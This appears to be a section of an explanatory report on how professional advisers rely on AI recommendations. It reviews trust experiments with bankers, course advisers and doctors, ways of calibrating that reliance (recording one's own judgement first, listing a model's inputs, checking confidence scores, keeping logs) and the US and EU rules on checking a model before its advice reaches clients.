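If clients follow an adviser because her involvement is comforting, they will do so whether she has corrected the model's mistake, added one of her own or changed nothing. Whether this helps them depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to follow a recommendation in 15 more decisions out of every 100, and that they would otherwise have done the opposite in those 15. If the advice is right in nine of the 15, customers make three more good decisions than they would have without the banker, but if it is right in only six, they make three fewer.

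In Guo and colleagues' terms, the banker has raised the customer's reliance level without helping him choose which recommendations to follow. The customer is most likely to lose out when the model performs poorly on his kind of case and the banker does not know it. The bank's customers would also have lost out if the network had been poor at recognising defaults, since they were especially likely to follow the banker on the riskier loans. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their welfare result where a model is unreliable.

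They also point out that keeping a human involved may be worthwhile for a firm even if she doesn't improve the advice, because customers are more willing to act on it. That is good for customers if the model makes better decisions than they do. But a firm could also sell more of a poor product by having an employee put her name to a model's recommendation without giving her the time or information to question it.

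### When AI visibly corrects the adviser

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when they see someone correct a mistake, which the bank's customers never saw. In their online experiment, 157 participants each played a student planning next semester's courses with a human adviser. They worked through screenshots of the conversation, were told to follow the adviser's guidance, and had no way to check it. The study therefore closely matches epistemic dependence, in which someone has to take a claim on trust because they lack the knowledge to test it.

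For some participants, everything went smoothly. For the rest, the student picked a course that broke the scheduling rules, and the adviser did not notice at first. In one version, the adviser then found the mistake herself in a rule book. In another, she asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, and it found the mistake. In the third, the assistant was monitoring the conversation and flagged the mistake automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

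Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use the same adviser again:

| Arrangement | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser asks the AI assistant to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI assistant checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The mistake lowered the adviser's ratings on every measure, even though it did the student no harm. Her overall trust rating fell from 85 out of 100 to 64 when she had no AI, and from 83 to 67 when she asked the AI assistant to check. Participants thought an adviser who had made a mistake was less honest and less caring, as well as less competent.

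People who had watched the AI assistant catch the adviser's mistake trusted the assistant no more than people for whom it had found nothing to correct. As the table shows, trust in the adviser fell least when the assistant checked automatically, so the assistant's presence may have limited the loss. But the differences between the arrangements were small enough to be chance, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could have missed a modest effect.

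After the AI assistant corrected an adviser's mistake, participants rated the two as a pair lower on two of three questions, even though together they had just produced a correct schedule. It is reasonable to trust the adviser less after she misses something, but a student who goes back to her will usually get the assistant's help as well. Trusting the pair less also makes some sense, because one caught mistake suggests that there may be others that nobody caught. Participants probably trusted the pair less than it deserved, since the assistant was always right when it stepped in, but they had seen it at work only once and could not have known how reliable it was.

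Because the assistant was always right, the study also could not show how people would have reacted to a false alarm, which might have damaged trust in the adviser, the assistant or both. Kim and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people held the adviser responsible for the mistake, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask participants who was to blame. The adviser was also fictional, and the advice was about planning a semester, where a mistake matters less than in a medical diagnosis.

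If real clients react the same way, an adviser has a reason to consult the model before the meeting instead of during it. She can then correct her mistakes in private and keep the client's trust. The client still benefits from the corrections but doesn't learn how often she needs them.

### Patients' opinions of doctors who use AI

Researchers studied patients' reactions to computerised help for doctors well before current AI systems existed. In 2007, Arkes and colleagues reported that patients thought less of doctors who used decision aids. Later experiments have produced mixed results. Most describe a consultation in a short text, or vignette, and ask people to imagine being the patient. The vignettes include the patient, the doctor and the computerised aid, but participants don't receive real advice.

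*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2019 survey of 398 current and former patients of a Dutch university hospital. Some imagined being the parent of a baby in intensive care who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. In both scenarios, a doctor recommended treatment, either alone or with the support of an AI system, and participants rated her from 1 to 7.

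In the arthritis case, the AI system made no difference to trust. In the sepsis case, the typical rating for the doctor's competence was 5.6 with AI and 5.8 without, and for her integrity it was 6.0 with AI and 6.3 without. Both differences could be due to chance. Women rated this doctor clearly lower on both qualities if she had used AI, while men did not. But this result needs confirmation in another sample, because it comes from 94 women and Zondag and colleagues looked for differences by five characteristics, including sex.

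A doctor can use AI in many ways, and patients may not react to all of them alike. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined visits to eye doctors. In some versions, an AI system only marked features on an image of the retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied the order of events, so that the doctor either looked at the image and the AI output together or gave her own assessment before looking at the AI output. The average ratings in that experiment, again from 1 to 7, were:

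| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI marks features; doctor looks at everything together | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI marks features; doctor gives her own assessment first | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis; doctor looks at everything together | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis; doctor gives her own assessment first | 5.35 | 5.67 |

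AI raised patients' trust when it only marked features, but lowered trust when it suggested a diagnosis that the doctor saw alongside the image. If the doctor gave her own assessment first, a suggested diagnosis no longer lowered trust. A study of only one of these arrangements could therefore have found that AI raises trust, lowers it or has no effect. The first experiment, in which the doctor always saw the AI's output alongside the image, also found that suggested diagnoses lowered trust, but it found no clear gain when the AI only marked features.

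Participants' comments help to explain these reactions. Many worried that doctors would rely too much on AI and that a wrong suggestion would bias their judgement. One accepted its use "only after a thorough independent formation of the diagnosis". People also felt more strongly that the doctor would overlook their particular circumstances when she saw the AI's suggested diagnosis alongside the image.

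These preferences make some sense, because a patient learns much more from a doctor's agreement with a model if the doctor reached her opinion separately, as in the earlier worked example.

However, the patient usually has to take the doctor's word that she formed her own view before consulting the AI, because he has no easy way to check. The vignettes also never revealed whether the AI system agreed with the doctor, which a patient would need to know to benefit from having two opinions. Participants in both experiments averaged about 25 years old, much younger than most people with some of the eye diseases in the vignettes.

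### Trusting the advice and following it

Patients who say they trust a recommendation less do not always seem less willing to follow it. In Schaffernak and colleagues' first experiment, trust in the decision fell from 5.28 without AI to 5.00 when AI suggested a diagnosis, but willingness to follow the advice stayed about the same. In the second experiment, willingness to follow the advice was lower when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis alongside the image than when the AI only marked features, but it was not clearly lower than when the doctor did not use AI.

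*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast in a survey of 1,185 US adults. In June and July 2024, participants considered six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator or a doctor with AI, and each participant saw each source twice. Rossi and colleagues compared the odds of a positive answer, such as the chance that someone agreed that they trusted a recommendation divided by the chance that they disagreed.

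The author divided the published ratios to compare a doctor using AI directly with a doctor alone. On this calculation, AI cut the odds of trusting the recommendation by 56 per cent but the odds of intending to follow it by only about 5 per cent. Patients' answers about what they would do give little sign that many would refuse treatment when their doctor uses AI, although their answers about trust alone might suggest it.

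People's intention to follow the doctor's recommendation depended far more on what she recommended than on whether she had used AI. The odds of intending to follow it were about three-quarters lower in a heart failure case about whether to go home from the emergency room than in one where a relative in intensive care showed signs of sepsis. In Schaffernak and colleagues' vignettes, every patient received a worrying result that called for action. They suggest that people may accept treatment as a precaution even if they are uneasy about how the doctor decided on it. They cite an earlier study by Detjen and colleagues, in which people trusted AI readings of mammograms less than doctors' readings but were still willing to have a biopsy that the AI recommended. A doctor who tells a patient that he needs no further tests may therefore lose more by mentioning AI than one who recommends a biopsy.

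Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments may also have missed an effect of AI on people's willingness to follow advice. Most participants rated their willingness highly, which left little room for AI to raise it. The researchers measured it with a single question, so they could easily have missed small differences. An intention to follow advice is also only a prediction about one's own behaviour. Of the studies here, only the bank experiment recorded what clients decided after hearing from an adviser who had used AI, and those clients were investing the researchers' money.

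### What disclosure does to trust

Some of these results seem to conflict only because they compare different things. A journalist could summarize the bank experiment as showing either that adding a human increases reliance or that mentioning AI does not increase it. Schaffernak and colleagues cite other evidence that people trust doctors alone the most, doctors with AI somewhat less and AI alone the least.

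To decide whether to replace its advisers, a bank needs to compare them with AI alone. An adviser deciding whether to tell a client that she used AI needs a comparison with the same advice from a human who doesn't mention using it. The vignette studies don't quite provide this, because the doctor in their comparison group doesn't use AI at all, so a difference in trust could be a reaction to the technology as well as to hearing about it. The bank experiment does provide it, by comparing the two groups that had a banker.

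The wording of a disclosure can also affect how clients react. Participants in Rossi and colleagues' survey first read that a risk calculator can easily explain its predictions, while AI can't always explain the rules it uses. They trusted recommendations from a doctor with AI less than those from a doctor with a calculator, and more of them preferred a doctor with a calculator than either of the other options. They might have been reacting to the lack of an explanation rather than to AI itself. The bank's customers instead read that the network was one of the most advanced applications of AI and, in a test, had identified 70 per cent of the borrowers who defaulted. This much more flattering description may help explain why the bank found no clear penalty.

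The kind of work may also affect how clients judge advisers who use AI. Yang and colleagues note that people generally value creative work less when they know generative AI helped produce it, perhaps because they appreciate human effort. But a customer who wants to know whether a borrower will repay may not care how hard the banker worked. In medicine, Schaffernak and colleagues cite studies, including one from 2025 by Reis and colleagues, that found less favourable opinions of doctors who used AI.

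Disclosure can lower a client's trust without making his reliance on the adviser worse. If he assumed that she had examined every detail when she had only read the model's summary, he trusted her too much, and disclosure may bring his trust closer to the right level. But if she examined the case thoroughly and used the model as a second opinion, the same loss of trust could lead him to reject good advice. "I used AI" is true in both cases, so it does not help him distinguish them. "I read your scan before I looked at the system's answer, and we disagreed about one thing" would help him more, provided it is true. None of these studies tested whether such a statement helps clients follow good advice and reject bad advice, or how clients react when they discover that an adviser concealed her use of AI.

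## How an adviser can calibrate, and what the rules require

An adviser can record her own judgement before seeing the model's answer, as when a doctor writes down her reading of a scan before looking at the system's. This is one of several methods that could bring an adviser's reliance on a model closer to what the model's accuracy justifies. Researchers have tested most of these methods on people making decisions for themselves, so we can only infer that they would help advisers. Laws and professional codes do cover advisers with clients, and most expect the adviser to be able to check the model but give the client much less to check it with.

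### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

As the earlier worked example showed, an adviser's agreement with a model is worth more to the client if the adviser formed her opinion separately. Writing down her first opinion also lets her check later whether she or the model was correct when they differed. Without a written record, her first opinion is hard to reconstruct from memory once she knows the outcome.

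Making an estimate first probably won't improve an adviser's choices much by itself. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, doing so did not help people choose when to follow the model.

Forming an opinion first can even reduce accuracy. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report three studies in which people used others' opinions to make estimates. Some could form their own opinion first, while a "blindfolded" group could not. The blindfolded group was more accurate in all three studies because its members weighed the opinions they received without bias, whereas the others relied too heavily on their own. The blindfolded group was also less confident and did not realize it was more accurate.

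Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a similar tendency in people who checked facts with AI, who gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement and less because they doubted the AI. The best arrangement used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and left the uncertain cases to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost no further benefit.

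An adviser whose clients expect a person to answer for the advice can't leave the easy cases to the AI. But she can treat her first opinion as one piece of evidence, and be slower to overrule the model's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, as long as the high-confidence ones are right more often.

### Finding out which facts the model lacks

An adviser has the best reason to depart from a model when she knows something relevant that it doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people do not reserve their departures for these cases. Instead, they tend to split the difference in the same proportion every time:

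final estimate = weight × own estimate + (1 − weight) × model's estimate

Suppose a model puts the chance of default at 20 per cent for each of two loans, and a banker puts it at 50 per cent for both. She knows that the first borrower's biggest customer has just gone bankrupt, which wasn't in the model's data. For the second loan, she has only the information the model used and a bad feeling. If she averages her estimate with the model's, she will get 35 per cent for both loans. That is probably too low for the first loan, where her extra information justifies giving her own estimate more weight, and too high for the second, where she should give it less.

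In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Their habit of averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm's predictions only because of information it lacked. This reduced error by 34 per cent.

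A list of a model's inputs is easy to use. It is shorter than the model's complete workings, and an adviser can use it to check whether the model already accounts for a particular fact. In the earlier experiment with prices of flats, people who could see a model's complete workings were worse at correcting an obvious mistake.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests how to put that question. The paper concerns forecasts that people supply as an input to an algorithm. It proposes asking a person how far the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use, rather than asking for a full forecast. It argues mathematically that, because people's judgements contain random error, asking only for the adjustment lets less of that error into the final prediction. The banker's adjustment for the second loan would be zero,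 however gloomy she felt.

The adviser can still use her first opinion there. She can leave the model's figure unchanged and tell the client that she had expected a higher risk, so that he can treat the recommendation as tentative.

A list of inputs can mislead an adviser if one input indirectly reflects a fact that isn't listed. For example, the list may not include the customer's bankruptcy but may include the resulting drop in the borrower's income last month, in which case a large adjustment for the bankruptcy would count the same bad news twice. General chatbots have no fixed list of inputs. An adviser can list what she typed in, but she can't know how the model filled in what she left out.

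### Using confidence scores only if they are calibrated

Many models give a confidence score with each recommendation. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the recommendations with a score of 80 per cent are right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when a system's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence, which was high, moderate or slight. They could then change their own answer. The system was right on exactly half the puzzles. People in a pilot study had answered about 26 per cent correctly on their own.

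In eight puzzles the system's confidence matched its answer, meaning it was right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. In seven the reverse was true, and in the remaining five the system was moderately confident. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence matched and by 2 points when it did not.

When the system was right but sounded unsure, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than not. High confidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice, although most who had started with the right answer kept it.

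The 20-point gain probably overstates how much a calibrated model would help an adviser. Fregosi and colleagues fixed whether each answer was right and then labelled it as calibrated or not, but a real system can be calibrated only across many answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in one in five of the cases it scores at 80 per cent, and an adviser can't tell from the score which ones. The participants were also members of the public solving puzzles, and they saw matched and mismatched scores mixed together in a fixed order. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a confident system, but weaker evidence of how much a calibrated one would help a professional.

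Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an exaggerated confidence score sometimes improved people's decisions, because people tend to misread probabilities. An exaggerated score might help a person who uses the model alone, but an adviser who repeats it to her client would unknowingly mislead him.

Before relying on a confidence score, an adviser can ask the supplier for a table that compares stated confidence with actual accuracy in cases like hers. If the supplier has no such table, she shouldn't present the score to the client as a probability.

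### Adapting support to the adviser's trust

An adviser's trust in a model rises and falls as she uses it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked such changes over 30 consecutive decisions. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each decision, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

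The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to different kinds of support. In one version, the AI added an explanation in favour of its answer whenever trust fell below 5. At those moments, people rejected correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often, depending on the task and the AI's calibration. In another version, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust rose above 8, and people then accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 per cent less often. Timing mattered, because showing doctors an explanation in favour of the answer every time made their final decisions less accurate.

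In the science task, people with high trust also made better decisions when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. It gave them nothing new to consider, and the AI wasn't doing any extra thinking.

An adviser could apply this without special software. If she notices that she is about to accept an answer because the model has been right all week, she can ask it for the best reasons against its recommendation and wait before deciding. No one has tested whether people can do this for themselves. In the experiments, the software acted on ratings that participants typed in, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably predict trust from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas a banker may wait years to find out whether a recommendation was right.

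### Keeping a log

To find out how a model performs on her own cases, an adviser has to write down what it recommended, what she did and what happened. Suppose a banker's log of ten loans looks like this, with "repay" and "default" as the predictions:

| Loan | Her first view | Model | Her advice | Fact the model lacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repay | Repay | Lend | – | Repaid |
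| 2 | Repay | Repay | Lend | – | Repaid |
| 3 | Default | Repay | Lend | – | Repaid |
| 4 | Repay | Default | Don't lend | – | Defaulted |
| 5 | Repay | Repay | Lend | – | Defaulted |
| 6 | Default | Repay | Don't lend | Lost his main customer | Defaulted |
| 7 | Default | Default | Don't lend | – | Defaulted |
| 8 | Repay | Repay | Lend | – | Repaid |
| 9 | Repay | Default | Lend | Won a new contract | Defaulted |
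| 10 | Repay | Repay | Lend | – | Repaid |

The model was wrong about loans 5 and 6, an error rate of 20 per cent. Her first view was wrong four times. She departed from the model on loans 6 and 9, and was right only about loan 6. Her advice was therefore right eight times in ten, as often as the model.

Ten loans are too few to show much about the model's true error rate. The two errors in the log don't firmly rule out either a model that guesses at random or an excellent one. A model that tossed a coin would produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers over ten loans. One of these has no errors, ten have one error and 45 have two, so a coin would do at least as well as this model in 56 patterns out of 1,024, or 5.5 per cent of the time. An excellent model with a true error rate of 5 per cent would make two or more errors in ten loans 8.6 per cent of the time.

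The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fit the log. If the model keeps making errors at the same rate, the author's calculations give:

| Cases in the log | Errors | Plausible range for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 to 56 per cent |
| 50 | 10 | 10 to 34 per cent |
| 100 | 20 | 13 to 29 per cent |
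| 400 | 80 | 16 to 24 per cent |

These ranges assume that the cases are independent and that nobody updates the model in the meantime. The range is even wider for a particular kind of client. If three of the ten borrowers were self-employed and the model was wrong about one of them, its true error rate for the self-employed could be anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent.

It takes even longer to find out whether her departures from the model help. With yes-or-no predictions, a departure helps only if the model was wrong, so she needs to be right in more than half of them. If her true rate is 60 per cent, she needs about 190 departures for a good chance of showing that it is above half. The staff of the German savings bank departed from their network in 30 per cent of cases, and at that rate she would need around 650 loans. Colleagues who use the same model can reach that number much faster by pooling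 their logs.

The log will also mislead her if some outcomes are missing. A customer who turns down a loan rarely hears what became of it. If the banker learned the outcomes of only the seven loans she recommended, she would see that her departure on loan 9 had failed but not that her departure on loan 6 had saved a customer from a default. She might conclude that she should stop departing. To avoid this, the bank would also have to track the loans that customers turned down.

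The short log above leaves out the model's full output. Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers*, a law firm's guide to US record-keeping rules, suggests advisers may want to keep prompts, other inputs and earlier versions of an output, especially for riskier uses. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently next month, so without these records nobody can reconstruct what the adviser saw.

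Courts may also want to see the log. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the record of the exchange between a person and an AI system as the main evidence for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. An adviser who expects this has a reason to keep a careful log, but also to write entries that will look good later. If she records her first view only after seeing the model's recommendation, the log will overstate how often her independent view matched it.

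### When outcomes come late or never

A lawyer who advises a client to settle will never learn what the court would have decided. For such cases, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how well a language model's recommendation survives changes to the question. They call the breadth of support for a recommendation its epistemic warrant. It comes in four grades, which they estimate with four sets of tests. Suppose the model recommends settling a dispute rather than going to court:

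| Test | What the lawyer does | If the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same question several times | No warrant |
| Rewording | Lists "go to court" before "settle" | No warrant |
| More detail | Adds that the client can't afford an appeal | Conditional warrant |
| Wider context | Asks about a similar dispute in another state | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four has strong warrant. The tests run in order, and the first failure determines the grade.

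Conditional warrant may be the most useful result for an adviser, because it shows which facts the recommendation depends on. If the model switches to "go to court" when the lawyer adds that the other side is insured, she knows to check whether they are, and the client may already know. Rewording can also show whether a lawyer's own view influenced the recommendation. The lawyer in an earlier example, who told the model that she was inclined to settle, can delete that remark and ask again.

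Vardi and Sedoc tried the tests on 100 two-option questions and on 40 more that experts had graded in advance or checked. For all six models in that comparison, recommendations with higher expert grades did as well or better on the tests on average, but the trend was statistically clear for only five. Recommendations with stronger warrant also tended to attract more agreement among people who judged the questions independently. The tests added information beyond the model's stated confidence, which is often too high.

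A recommendation can be wrong even if people agree with it or the model gives it consistently. A model that has learned a mistaken rule about settlements will repeat it however the lawyer words the question. The tests are better at identifying recommendations that deserve little reliance than at showing that one deserves a lot. The grade also depends on which model the lawyer uses and which variations she tries, and Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave open what counts as a reasonable variation.

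When an outcome will arrive but is delayed, early signs can help. A missed instalment in the third month is a sign that a loan may not be repaid, and the banker sees it years before the loan ends. An adviser can also test the model on old cases whose outcomes she knows, as long as those cases were not in its training data. Old cases may differ from new ones, but she can learn from the model's errors on them while she waits for new outcomes.

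### Who has to be able to check

The rules on AI in professional advice differ in whom they expect to do the checking:

| Rule | Who must be able to check | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | The health professional | Nothing under this test |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Staff who oversee the system | Notice, and in some cases an explanation |
| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer | Consultation, in some situations |
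| US investment advisers' duties | The adviser, and regulators through her records | Disclosure of material facts and conflicts |

US law normally treats software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA explains how it applies these tests in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January.

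In this non-binding guidance, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional which information the software needs, how it arrives at recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Several of these items, especially the list of inputs, match what proved useful in the experiments. The FDA also asks developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader.

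Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine data can escape regulation, but not if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

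The exemption depends on whether the software is designed to let a doctor check its recommendations, but it doesn't require any particular doctor to check them. It doesn't help patients check them either, and software that gives recommendations directly to patients still counts as a device. This makes the doctor the safeguard, which is reasonable only if she has the time and inclination to read what the developer provides.

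The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to overreliance, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

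Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision affecting them on a listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, leaves out many of the clients who depend most on an adviser's account of a model. A borrower could use the right if a bank refused him because of a credit score. A saver who hears "I wouldn't invest in this loan" probably could not, because he makes the decision himself and the system has rated somebody else. Article 86 also doesn't cover ordinary medical diagnosis.

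Most of these duties also do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so clients can probably make little use of it before those rules take effect.

American lawyers have had specific guidance on generative AI since July 2024, when the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities enforce their own rules. The committee says that lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits, verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and not leave legal advice to the tool alone. They must also tell clients who ask about their use of AI, and consult clients if its output will influence a significant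 decision, such as one based on a model's prediction of how a case will end.

The committee accepts that a lawyer need not always read everything. If a tool summarises a large set of contracts, she may be able to rely on it after checking a sample and finding the summaries accurate. If she checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, or up to about 100 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. Whether that check is enough depends on how much a bad summary would harm the client.

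### What investment advisers have to disclose, and what they do disclose

US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the client's best interest. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that this duty requires an adviser to investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing her advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and to disclose conflicts of interest fully and fairly. The requirement to investigate plainly applies to an adviser who passes on a model's recommendation without knowing what the model left out, although the SEC wrote it without AI in mind.

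The law firm Proskauer interprets the duty of care this way and advises firms to document what each AI tool is for, so that staff do not use it for something else. Law360's *Investment Advisers Should Stay Apprised Of New AI Risks* (2025) notes that the SEC's examiners again highlighted AI in their 2026 priorities.

Clients can read about a firm's practices in its brochure, which most advisers must file with the SEC. In *AI use and risk disclosure by investment advisers*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) drew a random sample of 400 firms and used a language model to classify the 388 brochures they could obtain. Firms disclosed using AI in 23.7 per cent of these brochures and warned about the risks of AI in 27.6 per cent. Among the smallest quarter of firms, 10.4 per cent disclosed using AI, compared with 43.8 per cent of the largest quarter.

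When the researchers checked the language model against human readers, about 76 per cent of the brochures it counted as disclosing AI use did so, and it found about 81 per cent of all the brochures that did. By the author's calculation, these errors nearly cancel out, and the true share is around 22 per cent. The definition of AI use affects the estimate more than these errors do. Other ways of defining AI use, choosing firms and weighting the sample gave figures as low as 9.9 per cent.

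In a Charles Schwab survey, about 63 per cent of advisory firms said they were using or trying out AI. The survey covered different firms and counted trials and office work that a firm need not mention in a brochure, so Chincholikar and Chawla reject the conclusion that some 40 per cent of firms hide their use.

Even a complete brochure would not help a client much with a particular recommendation. Merrill's revised brochure covers AI in a section on the risk of loss, alongside information security and cybersecurity, according to InvestmentNews' *Using AI carries specific risks for financial advice firms, warns Merrill*. A client who reads such a warning learns that the firm sees a risk in AI, but not whether a model contributed to the advice he received or whether his adviser agreed with it.

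In March 2024, the SEC issued its first two penalties over claims about AI, both for exaggeration. Delphia paid $225,000 because it had not built the machine-learning system it claimed to use on client data, and Global Predictions paid $175,000 because it could not support its advertised "AI-driven forecasts". Neither case involved a firm that used AI without disclosing it, so a cautious firm could conclude that saying little is safer.

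### A duty to question the model

These rules share the idea that a professional should question a model's recommendation before passing it on. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case about citations that ChatGPT had invented, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. Yao argues that the law on malpractice and negligent misrepresentation already fits such cases, in which a person carries out an AI system's proposal.

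An adviser has a moral duty to check a model's recommendation before passing it on. Her client comes to her because he can't make the judgement himself, and he usually can't examine the model either. The model's developers know its weaknesses but have never met him. The adviser is often the only person who can learn about both, and so the only one who can ask whether the model might be wrong in his case. She also vouches for what she recommends. Even if the model is usually right, she owes him some effort to check it, because he is asking about his own case.

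One objection is that questioning a good model will make the advice worse. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and an adviser who feels obliged to question it departs from it in 100. If she is right in 40 of these and the model is right in the other 60, her clients get 780 good recommendations instead of 800. Research on fact-checking by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that this kind of overconfidence is common.

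But a duty to question the model's recommendation need not oblige the adviser to depart from it. She can ask whether she knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, whether the model has a poor record on this type of case, and whether a small change in the question changes the recommendation. If she finds no such problem, she has good reason to follow the model even if she would have decided otherwise, and she can tell the client about her doubts. A rule that rewarded her for the number of times she overrode the model would be as misguided as one that rewarded her for complying.

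The duty could also become a formality, with the adviser ticking a box to say she has reviewed the output. Asking her to record something specific, such as a fact she checked or her own estimate before she saw the model's, would make that harder, though she could still invent an entry. The amount of questioning should also depend on the stakes, because spending an hour testing a recommendation about a £50 decision wastes her client's money.

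The strongest reason to doubt that advisers should have a duty to question the model is that many of them can't. The bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, for example, often did not know the reasons for a refusal. If the duty fell on them alone, the bank would have someone to blame, but its decisions would not improve. The bank chose the system and can demand test results, a list of inputs and a way to send a case back for review. If it gives its staff none of these, the duty should fall on the bank.
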